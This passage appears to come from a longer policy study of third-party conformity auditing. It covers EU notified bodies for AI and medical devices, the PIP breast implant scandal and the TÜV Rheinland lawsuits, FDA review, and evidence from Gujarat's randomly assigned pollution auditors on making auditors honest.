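Medicine has far more auditors than biometrics. The Commission has surveyed them regularly since 2021, and the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives results up to 28 February 2026. By then there were 53 notified bodies for medical devices and laboratory tests, up from 39 three years earlier. Of these, 52 could assess medical devices. They had issued 12,036 certificates for quality management systems and 6,203 for products, including renewals and other repeat certificates.

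Getting a certificate is slow. The survey asked each body how long a new one takes after it and the maker sign a contract.

| Time from contract to certificate | Quality management system only | Quality management system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% of bodies | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

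Agreeing on a contract takes less than two months in 65% of cases, though in about 1,300 cases it took more than six. If certifying a new AI tool takes 18 months and the maker wants the certificate by 2 August 2028, the maker and the auditor would have to sign by early February 2027. Team-NB thinks designations under the AI Act may begin at about that time.

Makers cause part of the delay by submitting incomplete applications. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the applications they receive are complete. About 9,700 of the 31,902 applications were for changes to existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates. The difference between the number of applications and the much lower number of certificates is therefore not a backlog.

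The bodies had refused 989 applications, about 3% of the total. The most common reasons were that the device fell outside the body's designation or that the application was incomplete. Lack of resources accounted for 30 of the 524 reasons recorded. The survey has no separate category for unsafe or ineffective devices, though a few of the "other" reasons, such as unresolved failures to meet requirements, may include some. The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how strict the auditors are.

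These figures count certificates and applications but not staff, and they do not separate AI devices from others such as hip implants or thermometers. They are therefore of limited use in judging the warnings from Team-NB, whose members are the notified bodies themselves. Team-NB argues that the one-year postponement does not make up for almost two years that legislators left "largely unused". In less than two years, authorities would have to designate the bodies, which would then have to assess the devices. Late standards will also complicate each assessment. The association expects bottlenecks and, eventually, "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices".

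Team-NB's members stand to gain from this forecast because it strengthens the case for a light designation procedure. The power to assess AI before designation also addresses part of the complaint. But the worry about capacity has independent support. In its proposal to revise the device rules, the Commission wrote that notified bodies' limited capacity had contributed to a risk of shortages. Legislators responded by giving older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, to get certificates under the current rules. Many of those assessments will compete for auditors' time with the first ones under the AI Act.

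The Commission is also trying to speed up audits. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), a notified body will have at most 30 days to review a complete application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the quality management system and 20 days to issue the certificate. If it has to review a product's file, it will have 90 days to do so, normally in parallel with the audit. The process from contract to certificate would therefore take about 140 days, compared with the 13 to 18 months that most bodies now report.

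The two figures measure different things, however, because the new limits pause while the company answers questions, up to four times during the audit and four during the product review. A maker that takes three months over each answer could still wait well over a year. The limits do not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, and notified bodies doubt they have the resources to comply, according to *Recent EU and UK medical devices developments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

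Since the AI requirements are part of the same procedure, the auditor will presumably have to examine the training data within the same 90 or 120 days. Missing a deadline is not a reason to refuse a certificate, so an auditor who is short of time could either exceed the limit or accept the company's own tests and finish on time. From 1 January 2028, notified bodies will have to publish annual reports on their performance, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*. The reports will cover times and costs, so the bodies will have an incentive to be fast and cheap but no similar incentive to be thorough.

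### Cost, duplication and the change of scope

Device makers complain that they have to prove the same thing twice. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, an article by the makers' association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker already has to prove clinical validity and monitor the product in use. The association says a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat this "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

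Article 43(3) doesn't create a separate pathway, which weakens this objection, but the requirements do overlap. The chest tool's maker will have to write a risk analysis that satisfies two laws, which do not always use the same terms. Complaints about cost have some official support, since the Commission found that quotations from notified bodies did not give manufacturers a reliable estimate of the total price. Under the new regulation, bodies must itemise their quotations and warn a manufacturer before costs rise by more than 10%.

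The amendments partly address duplication. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it will limit for products already covered by a law that gives equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. In principle, the Commission could remove the repeated parts of the chest tool's risk analysis and keep the rules on training data.

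Makers want to go further and take devices out of the Act's direct scope. Annex I of the AI Act has two lists of product laws. Products under Section A must meet the Act itself. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, legislators put AI requirements into the product laws instead. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B as part of a wider revision of the device rules, which a European Parliament summary (2025) describes as a way to reduce the burden on manufacturers.

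Parliament then tried to make the move sooner, through the AI Act amendments. In March 2026 it voted to transfer the Section A laws to Section B, according to *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a summary by IPN, a Portuguese technology institute. The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and MedTech Europe later acknowledged that the Council's position had prevailed. Machinery moved to Section B, but medical devices stayed in Section A. The EU will now settle the question in its revision of the device rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

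MedTech Europe says a move would not reduce oversight. Team-NB, which has no obvious reason to play down the AI Act, agrees in part, since the Act's requirements would go into the device regulations instead of applying directly. BSI opposes the move because it would make notified bodies and harmonised standards less important and leave more to later rules from the Commission.

The amendments' recitals state only that product laws in Section B will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Those articles cover risk, data, accuracy and oversight, but not the auditor's powers in Annex VII. If legislators moved medical devices to Section B and copied only those articles, the chest tool's maker would still need representative training data, but the auditor would lose the express right to see that data, a right BSI had just asked legislators to restore.

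Parliament's public health committee has approved amendments to the proposal that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In September, TÜV-Verband warned health ministers against using the device reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). The ministers agreed on their position on 8 December 2026, based on a compromise by the Irish presidency. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports the agreement but not its effect on AI.

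That day TÜV-Verband, the auditors' association, criticised the outcome in a press release, *Medizinprodukte*, and predicted fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. Its criticism suggests that the ministers kept some version of the move. The association would rather see less auditing and lower costs for makers with a proven record of quality than lower requirements for everyone. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a joint text. Until they do, devices remain in Section A, and makers have to prepare for August 2028 without knowing whether the Act will apply to them directly.

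### Changes after certification

Software makers fix errors, support new scanners and retrain their networks, so the program a hospital uses in 2030 may differ a lot from the one the auditor examined in 2028. Article 3(23) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the company starts selling the chest tool for children after an assessment that covered only adults, the intended purpose has changed and the tool needs a new assessment. Changing the colour of the tool's marks would normally not count as a substantial modification.

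Retraining is harder to classify, but the company can avoid some of the uncertainty by planning it. For example, it might state in its technical documentation that it will retrain the network every three months on scans from three named hospitals, and release a new version only if it finds at least 90% of the 400 cancers in a test set, with no more false marks than before. If the auditor accepts this plan in the first assessment, updates within its limits do not count as substantial modifications.

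The auditor approves these updates without seeing them, so the rule matters a great deal. Under the 90% rule, a version that really finds only 88% of cancers has about a 12% chance of passing by luck when tested on 400 cases. If the company trains five such versions and tests each on a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 47% (1 − 0.88⁵). A better plan would limit the number of attempts, or require the winning version to pass a second test on new scans. It would also state when the company has to stop and go back to the auditor, for instance if one hospital replaces its scanners.

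A plan accepted under the AI Act does not remove the duties in device law. The chest tool's maker must report planned substantial changes to its quality management system or range of devices, and the maker of a class III device must also report changes to the approved device itself. The Commission's new time limits give the auditor 30 days to decide whether a change needs further assessment, 90 days to assess it and 20 days to issue a supplement to the certificate. The total is 140 days, not counting up to five pauses in the first two stages. A company that retrains every three months could have a second update ready before the auditor had finished with the first.

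The AI Act's exemption for products already on sale gives makers a reason not to change them. Suppose the company starts selling the chest tool in July 2028. Retraining it later might improve it for patients whom the first version served badly, but could also make it subject to the full set of requirements, so the company might decide the old version is good enough.

### A public reviewer in the United States

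In the United States, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would decide whether the company could sell the chest tool. The company would pay a fee set under federal law and couldn't choose its reviewer. The company would probably use the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. The FDA aims to decide such cases within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

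FDA review removes the commercial tie between maker and auditor, but it does not guarantee a deeper examination. A 510(k) applicant compares its product with an earlier one, often without a new clinical trial, so a new chest tool can qualify by being similar to a mediocre one. The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, so a hospital can usually see what the company tested. European hospitals get less information because the regulation does not require anyone to publish the clinical evidence for a class IIb tool.

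American law also deals more directly with planned changes. Since December 2022 the FDA has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the future updates, how the company will test them and what results they must achieve. The company can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application. In Europe a change plan has to comply with two laws, and the device regulation has no equivalent provision.

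Under a 1997 law, the FDA also accredits private organisations to review some 510(k) applications. The maker chooses and pays the organisation, as in Europe, but the organisation only recommends a decision. The FDA makes the decision, normally within 30 days of receiving the recommendation. The programme excludes the highest-risk devices, permanent implants and devices that sustain life.

The FDA did not fully trust these reviews and routinely repeated much of the work. In an agreement with industry that took effect in October 2017, it agreed to end routine re-review. To make that possible, it promised to train and audit the private reviewers and publish figures on their performance. The figures include how long reviews take and how often the FDA finds a device equivalent. They do not show whether devices that went through private reviewers later harmed more patients than those the FDA reviewed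 alone, so the FDA's reluctance to rely on private reviews is better evidence that the paperwork was uneven than that the devices were dangerous.

After a notified body in Europe assesses a class IIb tool, no public authority reviews the tool before it goes on sale. National authorities do re-examine a sample of notified bodies' assessments, but they do not routinely publish how often they would have decided differently.

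## The PIP breast implants and the auditor that certified their maker

Europe's medical device audits became stricter largely because of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. PIP did this for more than seven years while its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, kept renewing its certificates. The resulting lawsuits produced most of the law on what an auditor owes people harmed by a product it certified.

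PIP sold nearly a million implants with defective gel between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. The true number is probably somewhat lower, since criminal investigators found that PIP started using the gel in October 2002. About 30,000 French women were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had implants removed. Gen Re (2019), a reinsurance company, estimated that there were more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide.

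### What TÜV examined

*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, gives the clearest account of the audits. TÜV approved PIP's quality management system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine their design. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued the certificate 19 days later. The file listed a medical gel made by the supplier Nusil, and nothing in it showed that PIP was filling implants with something else.

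TÜV made 13 visits to PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, lists eight visits before December 2008, all of them announced. TÜV ordered no product tests and did not regularly read PIP's business records.

Before each visit, PIP switched production to the approved gel, hid all traces of the unapproved gel and prepared paperwork that mentioned only Nusil. It also deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records. But it did not falsify the records of its Nusil purchases. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel, although it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years together. If each implant held 300 grams, PIP needed about six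 tonnes of gel that year.

| Possible check | Did TÜV do it? | What it showed or could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Read the procedures and the design file | Yes | An approved gel and acceptable procedures |
| Visit the factory by appointment | Yes | Production staged for the visit |
| Compare gel purchases with implants made | No, though its auditors did check the purchasing department | No approved gel bought in 2004 |
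| Ask Nusil how much it had delivered | No | Far too little for PIP's output |
| Visit without warning | No | The unapproved gel in use |
| Test finished implants | No | Probably the wrong silicone |

TÜV's auditors told the criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. So they had been in the right department to find a gap of several tonnes in those materials, and apparently missed it.

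Euronews (2021) reports that doctors noticed PIP's implants ruptured unusually often, and the scandal broke in 2010. France's health products agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March that year and found the unapproved gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and in 2016 a criminal court of appeal found its managers guilty of aggravated deception and fraud.

Injury reports would not have exposed PIP much earlier. TÜV argued in court, citing a report by the French authorities, that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, which was average for the industry. The rate rose only at the end of 2009. TÜV added that the rules did not entitle it to receive injury reports.

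### When must an auditor look further?

PIP was bankrupt, and its liability insurance covered only women treated in France, so for many women TÜV was the only defendant with money. A German patient challenged the insurance's restriction to France as discrimination by nationality and lost, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil in der Rechtssache C-581/18* (2020).

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Schmitt argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The German judges asked the EU's top court what the device law of the time, a directive from 1993, required of a notified body. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a press release on the ruling, gives the answer in three parts:

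- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- The body's work is meant to protect patients, but national law determines when they can claim compensation from it.

The second part gives auditors an incentive to examine very little, because an auditor that does so is unlikely to find evidence that obliges it to look further. How much the ruling protects patients therefore depends on what counts as evidence, and German and French judges came to different conclusions about the same auditor.

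### The German cases

The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. It accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had no reason for suspicion before December 2008. Schmitt's lawyers argued that closer checks were needed because the product was dangerous and a maker could easily swap the silicone unnoticed. The judges disagreed, because a general risk is not evidence about a particular device. They also refused to consider points from a French government report because Schmitt's side had filed it earlier without explaining its contents.

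Three years later, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) was more favourable to patients. A health insurer sued TÜV to recover about €50,000 it had paid for new operations on 26 women. It alleged, among other things, that auditors had noted deviations at PIP in 2001 and from 2004 to 2007 and that TÜV had failed to act on them. TÜV disputed this. The court held that patients have no rights under the contract between PIP and TÜV, but can sue a notified body for negligence if it breaches its duties under device law.

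The court was partly concerned about incentives, because if only the manufacturer could sue, an auditor would risk a claim for being too strict but not for being careless. The judges also pointed out that certification replaces approval by a public authority, and people can sue a public authority that neglects its duties.

The case went back to the court in Nuremberg, which had to decide whether TÜV had breached a duty. No German claimant seems to have won. In November 2023, TÜV Rheinland announced in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 other decisions in the company's favour, and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts had also rejected claims.

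### The French cases

French courts reversed their position several times. The table draws on press releases from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), on Le Quotidien du Médecin, and on the judgments of the Cour de cassation.

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence court of appeal | Not liable |
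| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 decision annulled, case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence, in a separate case | Liable; claims of 13,456 women admitted and 6,205 ruled inadmissible |
| May 2021 | Paris court of appeal | Liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Negligence upheld in the Aix case, damages to be decided again in Lyon |

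In May 2023 the Cour de cassation applied the Schmitt ruling and reached the opposite result from the German court. It agreed with the Aix judges that making 20,000 implants without buying any approved gel was an obvious anomaly. The anomaly was evidence that the implants might not comply, so TÜV should have visited without warning. The court also upheld the liability of TÜV's French subsidiary, which had carried out audits as a subcontractor.

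TÜV had objected that such a comparison was complicated. Auditors would have had to pick out one gel among the many materials PIP ordered, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for stocks. The objection is fair for a shortfall of, say, 10%, but much weaker when a factory triples its output and buys none of the gel.

The court annulled the award of damages because it contradicted the facts. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began, although auditors could not have noticed the missing purchases until November 2004. A woman who received her implants in 2003 may therefore find it hard to get compensation from TÜV. On the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) partly annulled the Paris decision too.

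French and German law differ less than the outcomes suggest. Both allow patients to sue a negligent notified body. But the French judges had the purchase figures from the criminal investigation, while the German court had to accept a finding that nothing had looked suspicious.

In February 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each in compensation, with an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, by the lawyers Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), reports two further rulings by the Cour de cassation, in January and June 2024. Both confirmed that a certifier can be liable for not making inspections it should have made, whether unannounced or prompted by the circumstances, if they could have revealed the defect.

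A notified body owes patients reasonable care in its own work, including a proper response to warning signs, but it does not guarantee that a certified product is safe. An injured person has to prove that the auditor was careless and that this caused the injury, which is difficult without the audit records. The PIP claimants in France had the help of a criminal investigation, which most people harmed by a product will not have.

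### Reforms after PIP

In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies for medical devices visit manufacturers unannounced at least every three years. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help a national authority examine a notified body. Until then each country had judged its own notified bodies, and a manufacturer could hire one from whichever country was most lenient.

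The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced visits compulsory, though only once every five years. During these visits, the auditor must test a sample of devices, or of material from the production line, against the technical file. For class III devices, surveillance also includes checking, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products, which nobody did at PIP. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

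PIP's fraud lasted about seven and a half years. If a manufacturer has to hide a fraud every day, one surprise visit has a good chance of exposing it, but with a visit only every five years, the fraud could run for almost five years before an inspector came.

Existing notified bodies also had to apply for designation again. There were roughly 80 for medical devices in 2012. About 20 had a new designation when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, and 52 had one by February 2026. The drop does not show how many were incompetent, since some merged, some gave up the work, and Brexit removed the British ones.

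The French medical journal Prescrire predicted that the stronger powers would take several years to have an effect and that courts would remain essential for holding manufacturers and notified bodies to account. It added that patients, victims and court experts were also hoping for rulings in favour of disclosing the clinical data these companies hold.

A Dutch review suggests that audited files can have gaps even when nobody commits fraud. The country's health inspectorate had breast implants from several makers tested and their technical files examined. It urged the makers to explain some laboratory findings and correct shortcomings in the files, according to an update on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. From June 2016 the makers worked on the files with their notified bodies, and the inspectorate then ordered a follow-up study of the changes.

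### The fruit net

The Dutch journalist Jet Schouten and an Oxford academic tested the system by presenting the plastic netting used to bag oranges as a mesh implant for women. The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* dates the test to 2015 and says the application included a fake literature review. A notified body in Austria saw "no problem" with the product. The story reached a much larger audience in November 2018 through the Implant Files, an investigation by 250 journalists at 59 media organisations.

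Schouten came close to approval but did not get a certificate, so a later stage of the review might have caught the fake. SNITEM, the French association of device makers, called the story one of the investigation's "enormities" and suggested it belonged with fake news, Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reports. The test also predates the 2017 regulation, so it is weak evidence about auditors today. But it shows how an auditor can be fooled by a file whose sources it has not checked.

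### From silicone to software

A notified body that examines the stadium company's face recognition system will also start with procedures and a file that the company wrote. The company could describe one product and sell another, as PIP did. For example, it could send the auditor a version with a strict matching threshold and sell clubs one with a looser threshold that produces more false matches. Or it could state that it trained the network on two million licensed photographs when its invoices cover only 200,000. An auditor could discover the second deception by comparing the invoices with the size of the data set.

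The AI Act does not require the checks that EU legislators added for medical devices after PIP. Annex VII provides for periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones, and the notified body "may" run further tests during an audit but does not have to. These rules are closer to the 1993 directive than to the regulation that replaced it. AI medical devices still get unannounced visits under device law, but a face recognition system for stadiums might never get one from its notified body.

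Some checks are easier with software because copies of a program are identical, whereas testing an implant destroys it and proves little about the next one. An auditor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the version it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy a club has installed. If the software runs on the company's own servers, the club has no copy and the company can change the program within seconds. The auditor could instead submit the same test photographs through a club's account at times the company does not know and compare the scores, which would probably reveal more than a surprise visit to the company's offices.

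A laboratory could establish that PIP's implants differed from the approved design. An AI system can match its file exactly and still work badly because the company tested it on the wrong people, and surprise visits and invoice checks would not reveal that. The harm from an AI system is also harder to notice. A woman with a ruptured implant goes to a doctor, who may report it, but a spectator turned away at a stadium gate may never learn that the software made more mistakes with people of their ethnic group.

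Courts have not yet decided what a notified body owes people under the AI Act. The Act's aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, so a judge could follow the Schmitt ruling and conclude that the auditor works to protect the public as well as to benefit the company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, leaves this open because it makes manufacturers and sellers liable but not auditors. People harmed by a credit-scoring or hiring system will usually have no auditor to sue, since the provider assessed the system itself.

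Device makers must now have enough financial cover for possible claims, in proportion to their size and the risk of their products. The AI Act generally requires notified bodies, but not providers, to have liability insurance. If a small provider went bankrupt after its certified system had harmed people, the notified body could again be the only defendant able to pay.

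## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Like most audited companies, PIP chose and paid its own auditor, which kept renewing its certificates. A single scandal cannot show whether the auditor would have been stricter if someone else had hired it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to an answer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how factories got their auditors, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

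### Strict rules, cheap audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

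The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports.

But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping measurements and making up the results.

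The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. By lot, 233 of them went into a new system and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, without warning and typically ten days later.
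- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories in the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen.

### What the auditors reported

| | Old system | New system |
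|---|---|---|
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit, according to re-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

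The limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of factories met it, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The re-checks showed no such bunching below the limit, as they would have if it had an innocent explanation, such as factories cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, probably because inventing a reading just under the limit was cheaper than taking a real one.

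The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In its second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incentives explain the false reports better than a lack of skill does.

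### Did the factories pollute less?

When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories in the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the fall at 28% for air and water together, which doesn't show this difference.

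The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, partly because many factories were so far above them. For one measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but the average in the re-checks was 191 at factories whose waste water got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that to about 148, still nearly five times the limit.

The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average effect depends heavily on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

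The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions and include only part of the cost of cleaning up.

### Four changes in one package

Every factory in the new system got the randomly assigned auditor, the pooled fee and the re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Testing them separately would have required far more factories.

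The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began, with no similar jump in the old system. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time.

The changes probably depended on one another to work. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings or accept a bribe. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would continue to bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would have a strong reason to skip them. The higher fee was about 21,000 rupees above the market price, which didn't fully cover the roughly 26,000 rupees of extra travel and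 tests.

The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors and re-checkers might get to know each other and start to collude.

Gujarat began requiring auditors to be assigned at random in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor audit firms can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since. India issued national rules on environmental auditors in August 2025, as reported in Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. These rules also require random assignment, according to an extract published by TaxTMI, a tax and law website. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that they will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

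### Auditors in other fields

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Difference between audits of the same factory | Change in violations reported |
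|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male one | 0.35 more |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear effect |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

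By these figures, seven more training courses are associated with about one more reported violation, a bigger difference than changing who pays. Experience also helped, though each additional year added less. The weak result for unannounced visits is a little surprising after PIP, but a factory can hide a worker's age or falsify a payslip every day, whereas PIP had to restage its whole production line for an audit.

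The effect of who pays is much smaller than that of Gujarat's package. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid usually had little chance to shop around for a lenient auditor. The study is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody repeated the audits, so Short and colleagues could count the violations that auditors reported but could not check how many there really were.

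In the market for carbon offsets, projects choose and pay the auditors who confirm their climate benefits. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined 95 projects that auditors had approved but earlier research had found to overstate those benefits. All were registered with Verra, the largest registry. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) reports that 64% of Verra's active auditors were involved, too many to blame on a few bad firms. Giles called this evidence of "a structural problem", according to Mongabay's *independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025). The study looked only at projects already known to be flawed, so it cannot show how often auditors are right.

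Italy provides better evidence on random assignment itself. Mayors there used to choose the professional auditors who check their towns' budgets, and 57% of auditors were reappointed for a second term. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which reached each town when its current auditor's term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, and the effects were strongest where the old auditors had been most likely to depend on the mayor.

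These auditors also advise towns on their budgets, so the improvement may reflect better advice as well as stricter checking. In 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Can anyone re-check an AI audit?

Gujarat's re-checks worked because two honest people measuring the same chimney get similar readings, and because the law sets a limit on those readings. Some parts of an AI audit can be re-checked in the same way. If a notified body reports that the stadium software raised no false alerts in 3,000 comparisons, a second laboratory can run the same version on the same recordings and should get the same result. This is easier than re-checking a factory, where pollution changes from day to day.

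The laboratory should also film some new volunteers, because retesting the same unrepresentative people would reproduce the original error. Filming new volunteers costs more, and the two results will differ somewhat by chance.

Judgements are harder to re-check than measurements. A second auditor could confirm that the credit-scoring program wrongly refuses 18% of reliable recent arrivals but honestly disagree with the first about whether that is acceptable. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check would then reward the first auditor for guessing the second's opinion. Verma and colleagues note that AI auditing lacks harmonised metrics and quality controls, as well as rules for fairly selecting and rotating audit firms.

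Bunching is also harder to spot without a common limit. If each provider sets its own maximum error rate, results may fall just below those limits only because providers chose the limits after seeing the results. An authority could still pay for re-checks of the measurements alone and leave the judgements to a separate review.

A bad audit report in Gujarat often led to nothing more than a letter, but under the AI Act, a provider that needs a certificate cannot sell its system if the auditor refuses to issue one. This gives an honest audit more effect, but also gives the provider more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

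### Assignment in a small market

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered than the new system could use. In the EU, only two certifiers had announced accreditation for face recognition by spring 2026. A random draw between two certifiers gives a provider its favourite half the time. The threat of suspension is also weak, because suspending one would leave the other with a monopoly.

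Re-checks reveal less when there are few audits. If an authority re-checks a random 20% of audits, the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad ones is 1 − 0.8*ᵏ*, or 20% for one bad audit and 67% for five. An audit team in Gujarat could produce hundreds of readings a year, so re-checks would soon expose a habit of inventing them. A notified body that issues five certificates a year would have only one audit re-checked. The authority would learn more by repeating one or two tests from every audit.

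Whoever re-checks the audits also has to be independent. The colleges that did this in Gujarat never audited the factories in the study. Two AI certifiers that checked each other would be direct competitors, with a reason either to find fault or to go easy on each other. A university or public laboratory would avoid this conflict of interest.

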